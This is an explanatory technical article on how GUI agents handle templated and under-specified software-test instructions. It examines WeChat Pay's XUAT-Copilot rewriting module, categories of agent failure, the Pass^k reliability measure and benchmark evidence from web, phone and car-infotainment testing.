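# Templated and under-specified instructions for GUI agents, and the effect of rewriting them

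## GUI agents, test instructions and kinds of failure

A GUI agent is a language-model system that operates software through its graphical interface, reading the screen and then clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. Earlier automation relied on scripts and fixed rules, which worked for software testing and repetitive office tasks. But people had to keep repairing them as layouts and workflows changed, as Zhang, He and colleagues recount in *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024). A GUI agent instead follows an instruction in ordinary language, so its performance depends a good deal on how well that instruction fits the task.

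Many such instructions come from software testing and were written for human testers. A tester who knows the application can understand a clumsy or incomplete sentence, but an agent may produce an action that the software cannot execute, or carry out one that nobody wanted. Remedies include rewriting the instruction before the agent acts, spelling out the steps, letting the agent ask the user, and limiting and checking what it does.

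### The agent loop

The agent receives an instruction and an observation of the current screen, chooses an action, and then observes the resulting screen. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the instruction, the screen information and a list of permitted actions, and turns the model's reply into real clicks and keystrokes.

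A GUI agent usually observes the screen as a screenshot, a text list of screen elements, or both. A screenshot shows everything a person would see, including icons and layout, but the agent must work out where to click. A text list gives the type, label and position of each button or box. It may be a widget tree, an accessibility tree or, on the web, the page's own structure. Zhang and colleagues note that this information is sometimes incomplete or unavailable. Many harnesses supply both forms, but neither shows the whole state of the computer. For example, a page can display "Saved" when the server has stored nothing, and an agent that looks only at the page cannot tell.

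A short form-filling task illustrates the loop. *XUAT-Copilot* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on automated testing of the Chinese payment service WeChat Pay, gives "Submitting Personal Information" as an example of a single test step. Suppose the phone shows boxes for a name and an identity number, a checkbox for accepting the terms, and a Submit button.

1. The agent reads the list of elements and types the name into the name box. The harness executes the action and captures the screen again, now with the name filled in.
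2. The agent types the identity number into its box.
3. It ticks the checkbox.
4. It presses Submit, and the application moves to a confirmation page.
5. The agent reads the confirmation page and declares the step finished.

The agent turned a three-word instruction into four actions and a decision to stop. The instruction doesn't mention the checkbox, so the agent had to infer from the screen that it mattered. The name and number aren't in the instruction either, so they have to come from somewhere else. In the WeChat Pay system, they come from a separate list of test data.

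### Test cases and templates

A test case is an ordered list of steps, often with expected outcomes, that someone follows to check that software works. Salva and Taguelmimt (2025), in *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, define it as a sequence of navigation actions followed by a sequence of assertions, which are statements that must hold at the end. In their example, each click has its own line, which names the target. The steps are to open a university's website, click "European University", click "ALL NEWS", and then assert that the page has links containing the name of a particular project.

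Some test cases are less explicit. User acceptance testing checks, shortly before release, whether software meets its requirements from the end user's point of view. It tests whole business processes, such as adding a bank card, and a large application has many of these. At WeChat Pay, software enumerates every path through a flow chart of the requirements and converts each path into a test case. Human testers then turn each test case into an executable script by trial and error on a test device.

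The steps are templated instructions because one sentence pattern has to fit every branch of every flow chart, so the program fills in the slots of a fixed template. The WeChat Pay template has one slot for what the system requests of the user and another for the result that the system then validates. Short instructions cause few problems as long as the reader knows the application and can try again after a mistake. In Wang and colleagues' 450 evaluation test cases, the average case had 7 steps and took 15 actions, so a step took about two actions on average, and a form could take many more.

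Mistakes also have somewhat different consequences in a test than in an ordinary task. The agent must follow the steps exactly because the test is meant to exercise one particular path, and a single wrong step spoils the case. Worse, the mistake can look like a defect in the software. Salva and Taguelmimt call natural-language test cases "inherently unsound" because an ambiguous step or a misbehaving agent can make a test fail even when the application works correctly.

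### Four ways to fail

It helps to separate four kinds of failure, all of which can happen on the form above.

An illegal action is one that cannot be executed, for example because its format is invalid or its target does not exist. The agent might call a function that the harness does not offer, or try to type into a "Surname" box when the form has only a "Name" box. Illegal actions are comparatively easy to catch because the harness usually gets an error.

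A wrong action is one that executes but is not the one the instruction called for. For example, if the agent types the identity number into the name box, the application may accept the text without showing an error, and the run then continues from an incorrect state.

An omitted action is a necessary action that the agent skips while continuing with the task. For example, the agent might press Submit without accepting the terms. The application may well reject the form, which would give the agent a chance to go back.

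A premature finish occurs when the agent declares the task complete while something is still undone. For example, it fills in both boxes on a form, ticks the checkbox and stops without pressing Submit. This can also happen after the agent has pressed the right button. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered websites so that some operations appeared to succeed but changed nothing on the server. In one run, an agent asked to return a purchase submitted the return, received the forged confirmation and declared itself finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status.

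Published studies do not use these four terms, and their own categories do not match. For example, Yin and colleagues classify stopping too early as a "belief failure". *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a "cognitive failure", along with misunderstanding the goal and following the wrong step of a plan. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of phone agents, gives premature termination its own label. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) counts failures of self-checking under the navigation or workflow failures they accompanied, so its totals do not show them separately.

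The counting rules differ as well. Choi and colleagues allow several labels per failure, so their four rates for a single agent on one benchmark (82.6%, 73.1%, 67.1% and 27.5%) add up to about 250%. *GUI vs. CLI* gives each failed run one primary label, so its rates of 61.3% for workflow execution and 38.7% for navigation and finding controls add up to 100%. Yin and colleagues also use one label per run, but a program assigns it by applying rules in a fixed order, and they leave out the 432 of 3,469 failed runs that fit none of their six modes. One mode, for runs with at least three action errors, has a count of zero because an earlier rule had already assigned every such run to another mode.

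Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies. Yin and colleagues found that belief failures made up 75% of the classified failures of agents that read the page as text, while failures to act effectively, mostly repeating the same action, made up 7%. For agents that saw only screenshots, the shares were 42% and 57%. The mix of failures therefore depends heavily on the harness, and a rate measured with one harness does not reliably predict the rate with another.

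These labels describe what the agent did, mostly on the assumption that the instruction was good enough. The most common label in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, "Disobey Specification", makes sense only if the specification was clear enough to follow. A wrong action can therefore get the same label whether the agent read the instruction carelessly or reasonably interpreted a carelessly written one.

### Ambiguity and missing information

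An under-specified instruction is one that does not settle what should be done. This can come about in two ways.

An ambiguous instruction has several reasonable readings, each of which would give the agent a complete task. If a form has one box for a home address and another for a postal address, "enter the address" is ambiguous. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent was told to add a note to a slide. The agent attached a comment, and every action executed properly. The run failed because the evaluator, the program that decided whether the task was complete, checked for speaker notes.

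An instruction can have one plain meaning and still lack information the agent needs. An agent told to "Enter the identity number" but not given the number can look for it elsewhere, ask for it, leave the box empty or make one up. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) met this problem while building *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. If the customer's script did not specify a payment method, the simulated customer could answer differently from one run to the next, and the final records would differ too. Yao and colleagues revised each script by hand until they were satisfied that only one outcome was possible.

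Ambiguous instructions and instructions with missing information need different remedies. An agent that guesses the meaning of an ambiguous instruction has a fair chance of being right, and a few extra words can often make the intended reading clear. If the agent has to guess an identity number, it will almost certainly be wrong, and rewording the instruction won't help unless whoever rewords it has the number. Whether an instruction is under-specified also depends on what comes with it. A screen with a single address box removes the ambiguity, and a list of test data supplies the missing number.

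### OSWorld and the measurement of reliability

Much of the evidence on GUI agents comes from OSWorld, a benchmark that Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu Linux desktop, with applications such as a web browser, an office suite and an image editor. XLANG Lab, which maintains it, says that eight tasks involving Google Drive can be left out, so many studies report on 361. Each task consists of an instruction, a prepared starting state and an evaluation script. According to Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, the script checks only the final state of the machine, so an agent may reach that state by any route.

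The best agent in 2024 completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks, against about 72% for people. By 2026 the strongest agents had passed the human figure. Some of the apparent progress may reflect better instructions. A major revision in July 2025 changed most of them, and XLANG Lab lists ambiguity among the more than 300 issues the revision addressed. OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 much longer tasks, is a separate benchmark, as Epoch AI points out. OSWorld's instructions come from forums, tutorials and the benchmark's authors, and read like requests from a colleague rather than templated test steps. Results on OSWorld are therefore direct evidence about under-specification, but only indirect evidence about templates.

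A single score also hides whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. Reliability, in the sense used here, is success on every repeated run of a task. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of it called Pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The denominator counts every possible group of k runs and the numerator counts the groups that contain only successes.

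Suppose an agent attempts three tasks, three times each, and succeeds 3, 2 and 0 times. For k = 1, the task scores are 1, 2/3 and 0, so Pass^1 is 0.556, which is the ordinary success rate. For k = 3, the scores are 1, 0 and 0, so Pass^3 is 0.333. The second task scores 0 here because one of its three runs failed.

The older measure, Pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, estimated for a task as 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k). It suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing code that has good tests. The two measures can move in opposite directions. The table compares the agent above with another that has the same success rate but spreads its successes differently.

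| Successes on the three tasks | Pass^1 | Pass^3 | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.556 | 0 | 1 |

The second agent can do everything and can be relied on for nothing.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report a wide gap between Pass@10 and Pass^10 for Agent S3, an agent harness, running with the model GPT-5. Over ten runs of each task, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks (Pass@10) and every time on about 36% (Pass^10). On roughly 42% of tasks, then, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, with the same model and the same instruction. Lack of ability alone does not explain those failures. The paper considers three other explanations: randomness in the model and its environment, differences in the plan the agent adopts from run to run, and instructions that can be read in more than one way. It also tests whether rewriting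 OSWorld's instructions would narrow the gap.

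## Process and result in templated test steps

The clearest account of what can go wrong with templated steps comes from XUAT-Copilot, the set of language-model agents that tests WeChat Pay. Wang and colleagues at Tencent, the app's parent company, described it in January 2024. They believed they were the first to use language models for acceptance testing, and *Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models* (2025) counts their system among the early industrial-scale examples on phones. One problem they met was that each test step contained two phrases that both looked like user actions, although the agent was supposed to act on only one.

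*Manual Tests Do Smell!* (2023), published a few months earlier, had already catalogued a related fault in instructions for human testers, where checks were written as actions and actions as checks. Wang and colleagues treated this mixture as a source of confusion for a language model, and added a stage that rewrites the instructions to remove it before the agents receive them.

### The template

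The fixed sentence opens with "System requests User to [PHRASE1]" and ends with "System validates the result feedback from User is [PHRASE2]". In a step where the user picks a bank, the first phrase is "select a bank for card-less binding" and the second is "selecting bank".

The template's designers meant the first slot to express the process (the stage or activity under way) and the second to express the result (what the actions should bring about). But "select a bank" and "selecting bank" name the same act. A model could reasonably conclude that it should select a bank and then confirm the selection, or that the closing clause describes a check and calls for no action. Wang and colleagues say the two phrases may confuse a model, but they give no example of a run that went wrong for this reason.

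Their solution is to treat the process phrase as context and the result phrase as the action wanted, because the process phrase often closely resembles the title of the app's current page. On a page titled "Select a bank", for example, such a phrase adds little to what the agent can already see. They do not report how often the two are similar.

The labels "process" and "result" depend on a phrase's position in the sentence, which does not always match its meaning. Another step in the paper has "set payment password" as the process and "submitting payment password" as the result. In ordinary English, the newly set password would more naturally be the result, and submitting it one of the actions that lead there. This mismatch does no harm inside WeChat Pay, where the program only needs a rule for which slot to keep. But someone with different test cases can't simply adopt the rule "keep the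 result and drop the process", and has to find out what each part of their own sentences does.

### The rewriting module

The module handles each step in the same way:

1. It extracts both phrases with a regular expression, which is a search pattern for text.
2. It applies a series of rules to turn the result phrase into a new instruction. The rules can draw on both original phrases.
3. It passes only the new instruction to the agents.

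Wang and colleagues published two examples.

| Process phrase | Result phrase | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|
| select a bank for card-less binding | selecting bank | `Select ${bank_name}` |
| set payment password | submitting payment password | `Submit payment password (Use numeric keyboard)` |

In the bank example, the module turns "selecting" into a command and drops the purpose of the selection. It also replaces the word "bank" with a marked parameter, whose value is in the list of test data. The original sentence did not name a bank, so an agent without that list could only have guessed. From the mark, the agent can tell that a particular bank is wanted and that its name is available. It is less clear how the name then reaches the agent. In the paper's description, a separate agent looks up test data only when the next action enters text, but in the paper's algorithm it does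 so for every action. Choosing a bank from a list is presumably a tap, so the lookup as described would not supply the name.

The password example uses a rule that Wang and colleagues call "information supplementary". WeChat Pay accepts a payment password only through a pop-up numeric keyboard. A model without this information may respond with an illegal command, so the rule adds "(Use numeric keyboard)". The harness has separate functions for typing into a text box and typing on the numeric keyboard, and the note in effect specifies which one the agent should call.

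Neither original phrase mentions a keyboard, so whoever wrote the rule had to know the app, which removing the process phrase does not require. The module therefore combines two changes, removing a distracting phrase and supplying missing facts, and there is no reason to expect them to help equally. It is also unclear from the published examples what the rules take from the process phrase, because someone who knew the app could write both outputs from the result phrase alone.

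Wang and colleagues left out the full rules for lack of space, so readers can't tell how many of the rules add facts, or what happens when the process phrase contains something the agent needs. *A Catalog of Transformations to Remove Smells From Natural Language Tests* (2024) describes its transformations in more detail, giving the fault each one corrects, the change to the text, any side effects and an example from the tests for Ubuntu. One transformation, Fill Verification, uses the text of an action to infer a missing expected outcome, such as "Dash appears" for a step that opens Ubuntu's application launcher.

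Rewriting at WeChat Pay does the opposite. The module turns a phrase from the clause about checking into a command, so the rewritten step no longer states an expected outcome. Another part of the system has to decide when the step is complete.

### The three agents

XUAT-Copilot divides this work among three agents, all of them prompts to the same language model. The operation agent reads the rewritten step and a shortened list of screen elements, then chooses one of six functions, such as clicking or scrolling. The parameter-selection agent picks the test data from possibly hundreds of candidates. If the chosen action is invalid, the operation agent receives the failed attempt and a prompt to reflect on it, then tries again.

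After each valid action, the inspection agent decides whether the step is complete. Its input includes the actions so far, the new screen and the instruction for the next step. The current step counts as complete if the app has reached a page where the next step can begin.

Using the next instruction to check the current step is sensible in an ordered test case, but rather indirect. If the agent selects the wrong bank and the app still moves to the expected page, the next instruction may not reveal the mistake. The last step has no next instruction, and the published algorithm does not specify how the agent judges it. Several later test systems instead compare each step with its own expected outcome.

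### What the experiment measured

The 450 evaluation cases came from WeChat Pay's own testing platform. The team excluded cases with bugs or other system problems, and every remaining case had already passed with a script written by a human tester. The experiment therefore measures whether the agents can carry out a test on working software, not whether they notice faults or how often they raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues describe the system's effectiveness as close to that of human testers, but the selection of cases guaranteed that human testers had succeeded on every one, after as much trial and error as they needed.

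They report Pass@1, with one generated script per case, and Complete@1, the share of all steps completed, pooled across the cases.

| Version | Pass@1 | Complete@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 22.65% | 25.25% |
| Three agents, without reflection | 81.96% | 89.39% |
| Full XUAT-Copilot | 88.55% | 93.03% |

Wang and colleagues do not name the language model behind these results, although they mention GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as models that understand screen descriptions well. They also do not explain who or what decided that a case had passed. None of the Pass@1 figures corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 450. For the full system, 398 passes would give 88.44% and 399 would give 88.67%. The figures may be averages over several runs, or the denominator may be different. Without results for repeated runs of each case, the figures do not measure reliability.

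The most striking difference is between one agent and three. The single agent received all three agents' prompts combined, and the team attributes its poor results to the length of that prompt, which they think leads to forgetting, invented details and inefficient planning. The two measures give this explanation some support. The single agent failed 77.35% of cases and left 74.75% of steps incomplete. If failed cases were about as long as the others, it left about 97% of the steps in its failed cases incomplete, compared with about 61% for the full system. On that assumption, most of the single agent's failures must have come at the first step. An agent that misread an occasional phrase would probably have got further before failing.

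No version in the experiment removes only the rewriting module. One variant merges the agents and the other removes the reflection prompt, and Wang and colleagues mention no change to the instructions in either. The rise from 22.65% to 88.55% therefore can't be credited to rewriting. The module might account for many or hardly any of the successes that all three versions share.

The paper also has little information on illegal and wrong actions. It counts neither, and it explicitly mentions an illegal command only when explaining the keyboard rule. Some indirect evidence comes from reflection, which is used only after an invalid action. Removing reflection lowered Pass@1 by 6.59 percentage points, which suggests that invalid actions remained fairly common after rewriting, although some of the difference could be chance.

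### Separating deletion from added information

A fairly small experiment could settle much of this by running the same three agents on four versions of each step, with and without the process phrase, and with and without added facts such as the keyboard note. If removing the process phrase made little difference and adding the facts made a large one, the main fault in the original steps would be missing information rather than the confusing template.

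An early mistake affects the score of every later step. A method in *Specializing LLM Agents for Natural Language GUI Test Execution* (Bardet, Zermache and colleagues, 2026) would help. A larger, trusted model carries out each navigation step from the same starting screen as the agent under test. If the two end up in different states, the test continues from the trusted model's state. Measurements made without this correction differed by up to 44%, with the largest gap for navigation by a small model, Qwen2.5 3B. With the correction, researchers could score each reworded step more or less on its own.

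The closest published experiment on added information also comes from WeChat. *Enabling Cost-Effective UI Automation Testing with Retrieval-Based LLMs* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents CAT, a tool that turns a short task description into a list of actions. CAT first searches past tests for the most similar description and shows the model that description and its correct actions. For "open settings", the actions are to tap "me" and then "settings".

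CAT completed 90% of 2,010 task descriptions with one retrieved example, 66% with several and 50% with none. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop with several examples to longer prompts, which led the model to fail to follow instructions and make formatting errors. So information about the app can help a great deal, but more text is not always better. The example also shows the model the answer format, so knowledge of the app may not explain the whole gain. CAT's descriptions do not follow the two-phrase template, so these results do not test the effect of removing process wording.

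### When a phrase names both a page and an action

The case for dropping process wording is strongest when it only repeats the page title, and weaker when the title tells the agent where an action belongs. *An Empirical Study of Gemini 3 for Detecting Natural Language Test Smells* (Lucas, Gheyi and colleagues, 2026) has good examples from Ubuntu's manual tests. A "test smell" is a recurring fault in the way tests are written.

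One step in a 51-step installation test reads "On Keyboard Layout select No and press Enter". WeChat Pay's logic would treat "Keyboard Layout" as context and remove it, leaving "Select No and press Enter". This works on the right page. But if an earlier action failed and the installer is showing a different yes-or-no question, the shortened instruction still makes sense, so the agent may answer the wrong question without any error. The page name is redundant only while the test is going to plan, because the agent needs it to notice when it is on the wrong page.

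A harder example is "At 'Write changes to disks', verify that everything is right and select YES". Here the page title reads like a command. Comparing the phrase with the title on the screen would correctly identify it as context, which supports WeChat Pay's approach. But the step also contains a check that should come before the action. If a rule reduced the step to "Select YES", the agent would approve the changes without checking them.

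The same thing could happen with WeChat Pay's steps. A user might enter a payment password both when first setting it and when approving a purchase. The rewritten instruction "Submit payment password" fits both cases, while the discarded phrase "set payment password" fits only the first. The current screen will usually make clear which is meant, but then the instruction depends on the agent being on the correct screen.

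A safer version keeps the page name and marks it as a condition: "When the page title is 'Keyboard Layout', select No and press Enter." The writer should also state what to do on any other page, which is usually to stop and report the difference. These additions make the step somewhat more complicated. Under the rules Lucas and colleagues gave Gemini 3, the word "when" alone marks a step as having a fault called Conditional Test, because a tester may not know what to do if the condition is false.

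Some steps describe neither a process nor a result. For example, "Please ensure you have full control over the network" describes something that must be true before the test starts. Gemini 3 labelled it both as a misplaced precondition and as a misplaced verification. Under the rules, the word "ensure" is a cue for both labels, and the test had no separate field for preconditions, which might have resolved the ambiguity.

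Test steps often mix up actions, checks and preconditions. In 100 Ubuntu test cases with 2,618 steps, Gemini 3 found 303 checks written as actions, 139 actions written as checks and 43 misplaced preconditions. Checks written as actions appeared in 76 of the 100 cases. These counts are approximate, because the model's labels exactly matched one researcher's for 87 of the 103 steps labelled by hand. They also don't measure how much harm a misplaced phrase does to a person or an agent.

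### Keeping the condition, action and outcome

Later systems mostly keep the parts of a test step and give each its own function. *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (2025) represents a test as a table with actions in one column and checks in the other. Its main system, PinATA, uses one agent to carry out the actions and another to judge the checks.

*WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin et al., 2026) goes further by dividing each step into a condition, an action and an expectation. The system checks the condition before acting and the expectation afterwards. For the WeChat Pay bank step, the condition might be that the bank-selection page is open, the action might be to select the named bank, and the expectation might be that the screen shows that bank. This format keeps the purpose of the selection and the outcome to look for, while still giving the agent only one instruction to act on.

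Separating the parts is not enough to make an agent work. On Teoh and colleagues' 100 web tests, PinATA completed 8%, while LaVague, an agent that makes no checks, completed 64%. WebTestPilot completed 99%, but it also finds and operates screen elements differently, so this comparison can't show how much the three-part division contributed.

The division can go wrong too, because a language model performs it. Teoh and colleagues rewrote the test descriptions in several ways and ran WebTestPilot again. With GPT-4.1, completion fell from 100% to 93% when they added typos and filler words, and to 70% when they changed the style, summarised the text, or removed a tenth of the sentences at random. Removing sentences may well have removed necessary information, but changing the style was supposed to leave the content intact. Teoh and colleagues observed that models left out steps or added redundant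 ones when dividing up the altered text, and concluded that accurate parsing was the strongest predictor of success.

The size of these falls is uncertain. All but one of the completion rates in the experiment are consistent with a total of 27 tests, which is the number for only one of the four web applications. If that was the total, a fall from 100% to 70% would mean eight more failures. The scoring also uses strict boundaries between steps, so an agent could fail for dividing the right actions into a different number of steps.

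WeChat Pay largely avoids this problem because its steps always follow the same template. A regular expression can therefore find both phrases without a model having to interpret the sentence. A program could also pass the process phrase on as a condition to check, which would take little more work than discarding it.

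## Condensed steps, screen context and input methods

A clearly worded step can still leave out most of what the agent has to do. Wang and colleagues describe steps in WeChat Pay's test cases that stand for a whole series of actions, and steps that require different actions on different pages. The keyboard rule in their rewriting module suggests a third problem, which is that an agent may know what to enter but not how the app accepts it. One step can have all three problems, and each requires different information to fix.

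### Condensed steps

A condensed step names one result that takes several actions to achieve. "Submitting Personal Information", the form-filling step from the first section, is an example. Because the phrase doesn't list the fields or specify the last action, an agent may skip some fields or stop too early.

Each hidden action may also need its own value. About 80% of the actions in WeChat Pay involve submitting information. If the list of test data contains both a cardholder's name and an account holder's name, the condensed step doesn't specify which one to enter.

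*AUITestAgent* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese shopping platform Meituan, was an early attempt to treat condensed steps separately. This phone-testing tool first uses a language model to classify each command as specific or concise. It turns a specific command into a list of single actions and executes them in order. For a concise command, it adds a planning agent, which writes the specific steps, and a monitoring agent, which checks whether the goal has been reached and reports back to the planner. Hu and colleagues reserved these agents for concise commands because extra agents cost more and may invent details.

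They also proposed measuring vagueness by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number of commands in the text. "View the detail page of the first notification in the notifications list" is one command that takes three actions, so it scores 3, while a text that spells out three clicks scores 1.

Hu and colleagues graded each task's difficulty by adding its vagueness score to its number of actions. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the tool completed all ten tasks at the easiest level, eight of ten at the middle level and five of ten at the hardest. Condensed wording alone can't explain this drop, because the harder tasks also took more actions. One of the hardest, a job search, scored only 1.5 for vagueness but took six actions. They did not test a version that handled all commands the same way, so the benefit of sorting them is unknown.

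### Steps that depend on the screen

The same words can require different actions on different pages. Wang and colleagues give the example of "Confirming the Information". On some feedback pages, the agent only has to click the confirmation button, but on some agreement pages it has to scroll down, tick a checkbox and then click.

The screen shows what this step requires, so the step is not quite ambiguous, but the agent has to see enough of the screen. If the checkbox is below the visible area, an agent that immediately clicks the confirmation button has omitted two actions and may not understand why the page doesn't change. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*. The web agent SeeAct needed a table column that it could reach only by scrolling sideways. It repeatedly concluded that nothing on the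 page matched, and stopped.

Writing out the longer sequence in advance can make matters worse. "Scroll down, tick the box and click Confirm" is correct on the agreement page, but the feedback page has no box to tick. The agent may attempt an illegal action there or tick an unrelated box. The writer therefore has to know which page will appear, or state a condition. WeChat Pay's rewriting rules work from the two phrases in the template, so they can distinguish the pages only if those phrases indicate which page will appear.

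### Input methods

Knowing input methods means knowing how to operate a control, as opposed to what to enter in it. One example is knowing how to use WeChat Pay's numeric keypad. Date fields also require this knowledge. If an agent types 3 April as "04/03" in a box that expects the day first, the app records 4 March without any error. A date picker may discard the chosen date unless the user presses Done. Other controls require a long press and do something else when tapped.

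*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured these difficulties on 2,910 short web tasks covering 97 types of control. The tasks took a person a median of two steps. Averaged over six models and four ways of observing and operating the page, agents completed 91.6% of tasks with buttons, links, tabs and similar controls, but 71.2% of date and time tasks. Success was 48.9% for pickers that set a range of dates and times, and 53.1% for the browser's own dropdown lists, which took a person between one and two steps.

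The instructions usually made the wanted result clear, so many failures came later. In editable tables, for example, agents found the correct row but did not open the cell for editing, or did not save the change in the way the table required. Guan and colleagues classified failed runs in two ways:

| Cause of failure | Rule-based labels, five models | Language-model labels, one model |
|---|---|---|
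| Missing procedure for the control | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Missing final step, such as Apply or Save | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Inability to set a continuous value precisely | 20.2% | No separate category |

A better instruction could plausibly help with the first two causes, which together account for 21% or 44% of failures, depending on the method. Guan and colleagues warn against comparing the columns directly, because the models and categories differ. These shares overstate what rewording could achieve, since some instructions already included the final click. The figure for continuous values is also uncertain, because the rules treated a failed slider task as a calibration error unless the record of the run suggested otherwise.

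*FineState-Bench* (2026) reports much worse results, with almost no success at setting exact dates, times, colours, ratings and dropdown values. Its instructions are also plain, such as "Select December 25, 2024 from the date picker". But in its published examples the model gives a single final click point, while Guan and colleagues allowed up to 20 steps. The near-zero results may therefore be weak evidence about an agent that can click, check the screen and correct itself.

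Sometimes the missing knowledge is what a word means in a particular application. The click-widget task in MiniWoB++, an older collection of small web tasks, requires the agent to click a specified type of control. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, found that when the task asked for a "text widget", the evaluator rejected both text input boxes and larger text areas, though most people would call either one a text widget.

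Their agent completed click-widget on the first attempt in 64% of 25 runs, compared with 100% for each of the nine other single-step tasks. Its success rate rose to 96% with three attempts and 100% with five. The harness reported each failure and discouraged the agent from repeating the same click, so the agent could find the answer by elimination without learning what "text widget" meant. Defining the term in the instruction could have made the first attempt a fair test.

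### One step with all three gaps

Suppose the personal-information form from the first section also has a date-of-birth field, and the test step is still "Submitting Personal Information". New customers see an empty form, while returning customers see their stored details and a Submit button. The date field opens a set of scroll wheels and discards the date unless the user presses Done. The identity-number box rejects spaces, but the test data contain them.

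The condensed wording hides the separate entries, the checkbox and the final click. The screen determines whether the agent has to make those entries at all. And an agent that makes every entry can still fail, because it typed a space or closed the date wheels without pressing Done. An explicit version might look like this:

| Explicit instruction | Source of the added words |
|---|---|
| If the form is empty, type "Li Na" in the Name box. | Screen: the empty form and the box. Test data: the name. |
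| Type "44710926" in the Identity number box, without spaces. | Screen: the box. Test data: the number. Prior knowledge: "without spaces". |
| Open Date of birth, set the wheels to 3 April 1990 and press Done. | Screen: the field, wheels and button. Test data: the date. Prior knowledge: the need to press Done. |
| Tick "I accept the terms" and press Submit. | Screen: the checkbox and button. |
| If the stored details appear instead, just press Submit. | Screen: the stored details. Prior knowledge: that some customers see this page. |

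Most of the added words describe things the agent can see when it reaches the page, and the values can stay in the list of test data. The prior knowledge is harder to replace, because the agent may discover it only by making a mistake. A shorter rewrite could therefore be nearly as useful: "Submit personal information (no spaces in the identity number; press Done after setting the date)." This version would also remain correct if a layout change made the explicit one wrong. However, the agent would have to notice the checkbox and choose the right values itself, which a weaker model may not do.

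### Evidence from car infotainment tests

Tests of car infotainment systems, the built-in screens that control media, settings and climate, show how these gaps appear in industrial use. In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) gave a set of agents 30 scenarios on a car manufacturer's test bench. One sentence described each scenario, including where to go, what to do and what result to expect. The team excluded scenarios with ambiguous success criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran every scenario first, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 repeated those that ended in a reported defect or error.

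After the repeats, 28 scenarios had a verdict and two had ended in errors. Twenty verdicts were correct, with the agents passing 15 working functions and detecting all five faults. The other eight were false alarms, in which the agents reported a defect in a function that worked.

Azevedo and colleagues attribute four of the false alarms to the language models and four to the framework around them. The model errors included following the wrong menu path, running out of steps while searching, and misreading the effect of an action on the status bar. The framework problems included unsupported gestures such as pressing, holding and dragging; brief screen changes that separate screenshots missed; and missing knowledge of how to operate particular elements.

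The authors do not say how many of the four framework failures had each cause, though the causes need different remedies. A sentence in the scenario might explain how to operate an element, but only a change to the software can add a gesture. The authors suggest glossaries and navigation maps to reduce model errors, and more gestures to address the framework's limits, but they did not test either.

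Two scenarios needed an upward swipe along a path that the screen did not indicate. On the first pass, Sonnet reported one as a defect and the other ended in an error, but Opus completed both with the same instructions. A stronger model can thus sometimes make up for missing information about input methods. Azevedo and colleagues point out that drivers might struggle with the swipe too. If a test is meant to find out whether people can use the screen, explaining the gesture to the agent would hide the problem.

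The repeated runs also show that the length of a request is a poor predictor of the work involved. Switching Bluetooth on or off took an average of 26 model calls, and Sonnet's verdict was correct in all five runs. Switching the Wi-Fi access point took about 80 calls because the control was deep in the menus. Of those five runs, one passed, two reported a false defect and two ended in errors.

Volvo put some of the missing knowledge into its custom testing harness, described in *Build or Adopt?* (Khoee, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The harness adds a fixed set of domain hints to every prompt, including the waiting time for pop-up dialogs. Separate helper agents scroll to an item, enter text, set number pickers and wait for a condition to hold. Testers don't have to repeat these methods in every test case, and the team can correct them in one place. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' tool at Meituan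 matched a collection of labelled icons against the screen to explain buttons that had no text.

Khoee and colleagues compared Volvo's harness with two general-purpose ones, Claude Code and OpenCode, on 66 infotainment tests. All configurations succeeded in 55–61% of runs, with no significant difference between harnesses using the same model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints, because the harnesses also differed in how they chose actions and remembered earlier steps, and the general-purpose ones had their own instructions about the test environment. A weakness elsewhere in Volvo's harness could have offset an advantage from the hints. The comparison also doesn't measure the value of the helper agents, because all the harnesses could use the same ones.

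The form of the instructions may matter more than these results suggest. The infotainment instructions spelled out the steps, such as opening the climate app, turning the floor air on and turning it off again. On Google Maps, where each instruction stated only a goal, OpenCode succeeded in 80–87% of runs and Volvo's harness in 53–73%. Khoee and colleagues think that the general-purpose harnesses do better when the agent has to plan and recover from mistakes. But the application and the device changed along with the form of the instructions, so the cause is uncertain.

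### What rewording cannot repair

If a person who knew the application couldn't complete a step using only the harness's observations and actions, the harness needs to change. WeChat Pay's harness, for instance, has functions for clicking, entering text, going back, scrolling and swiping, but none for a long press. The instruction "Hold the message until a menu appears" would be clear, but the agent could only call a function that doesn't exist, which is an illegal action, or substitute an ordinary click, which is probably the wrong action.

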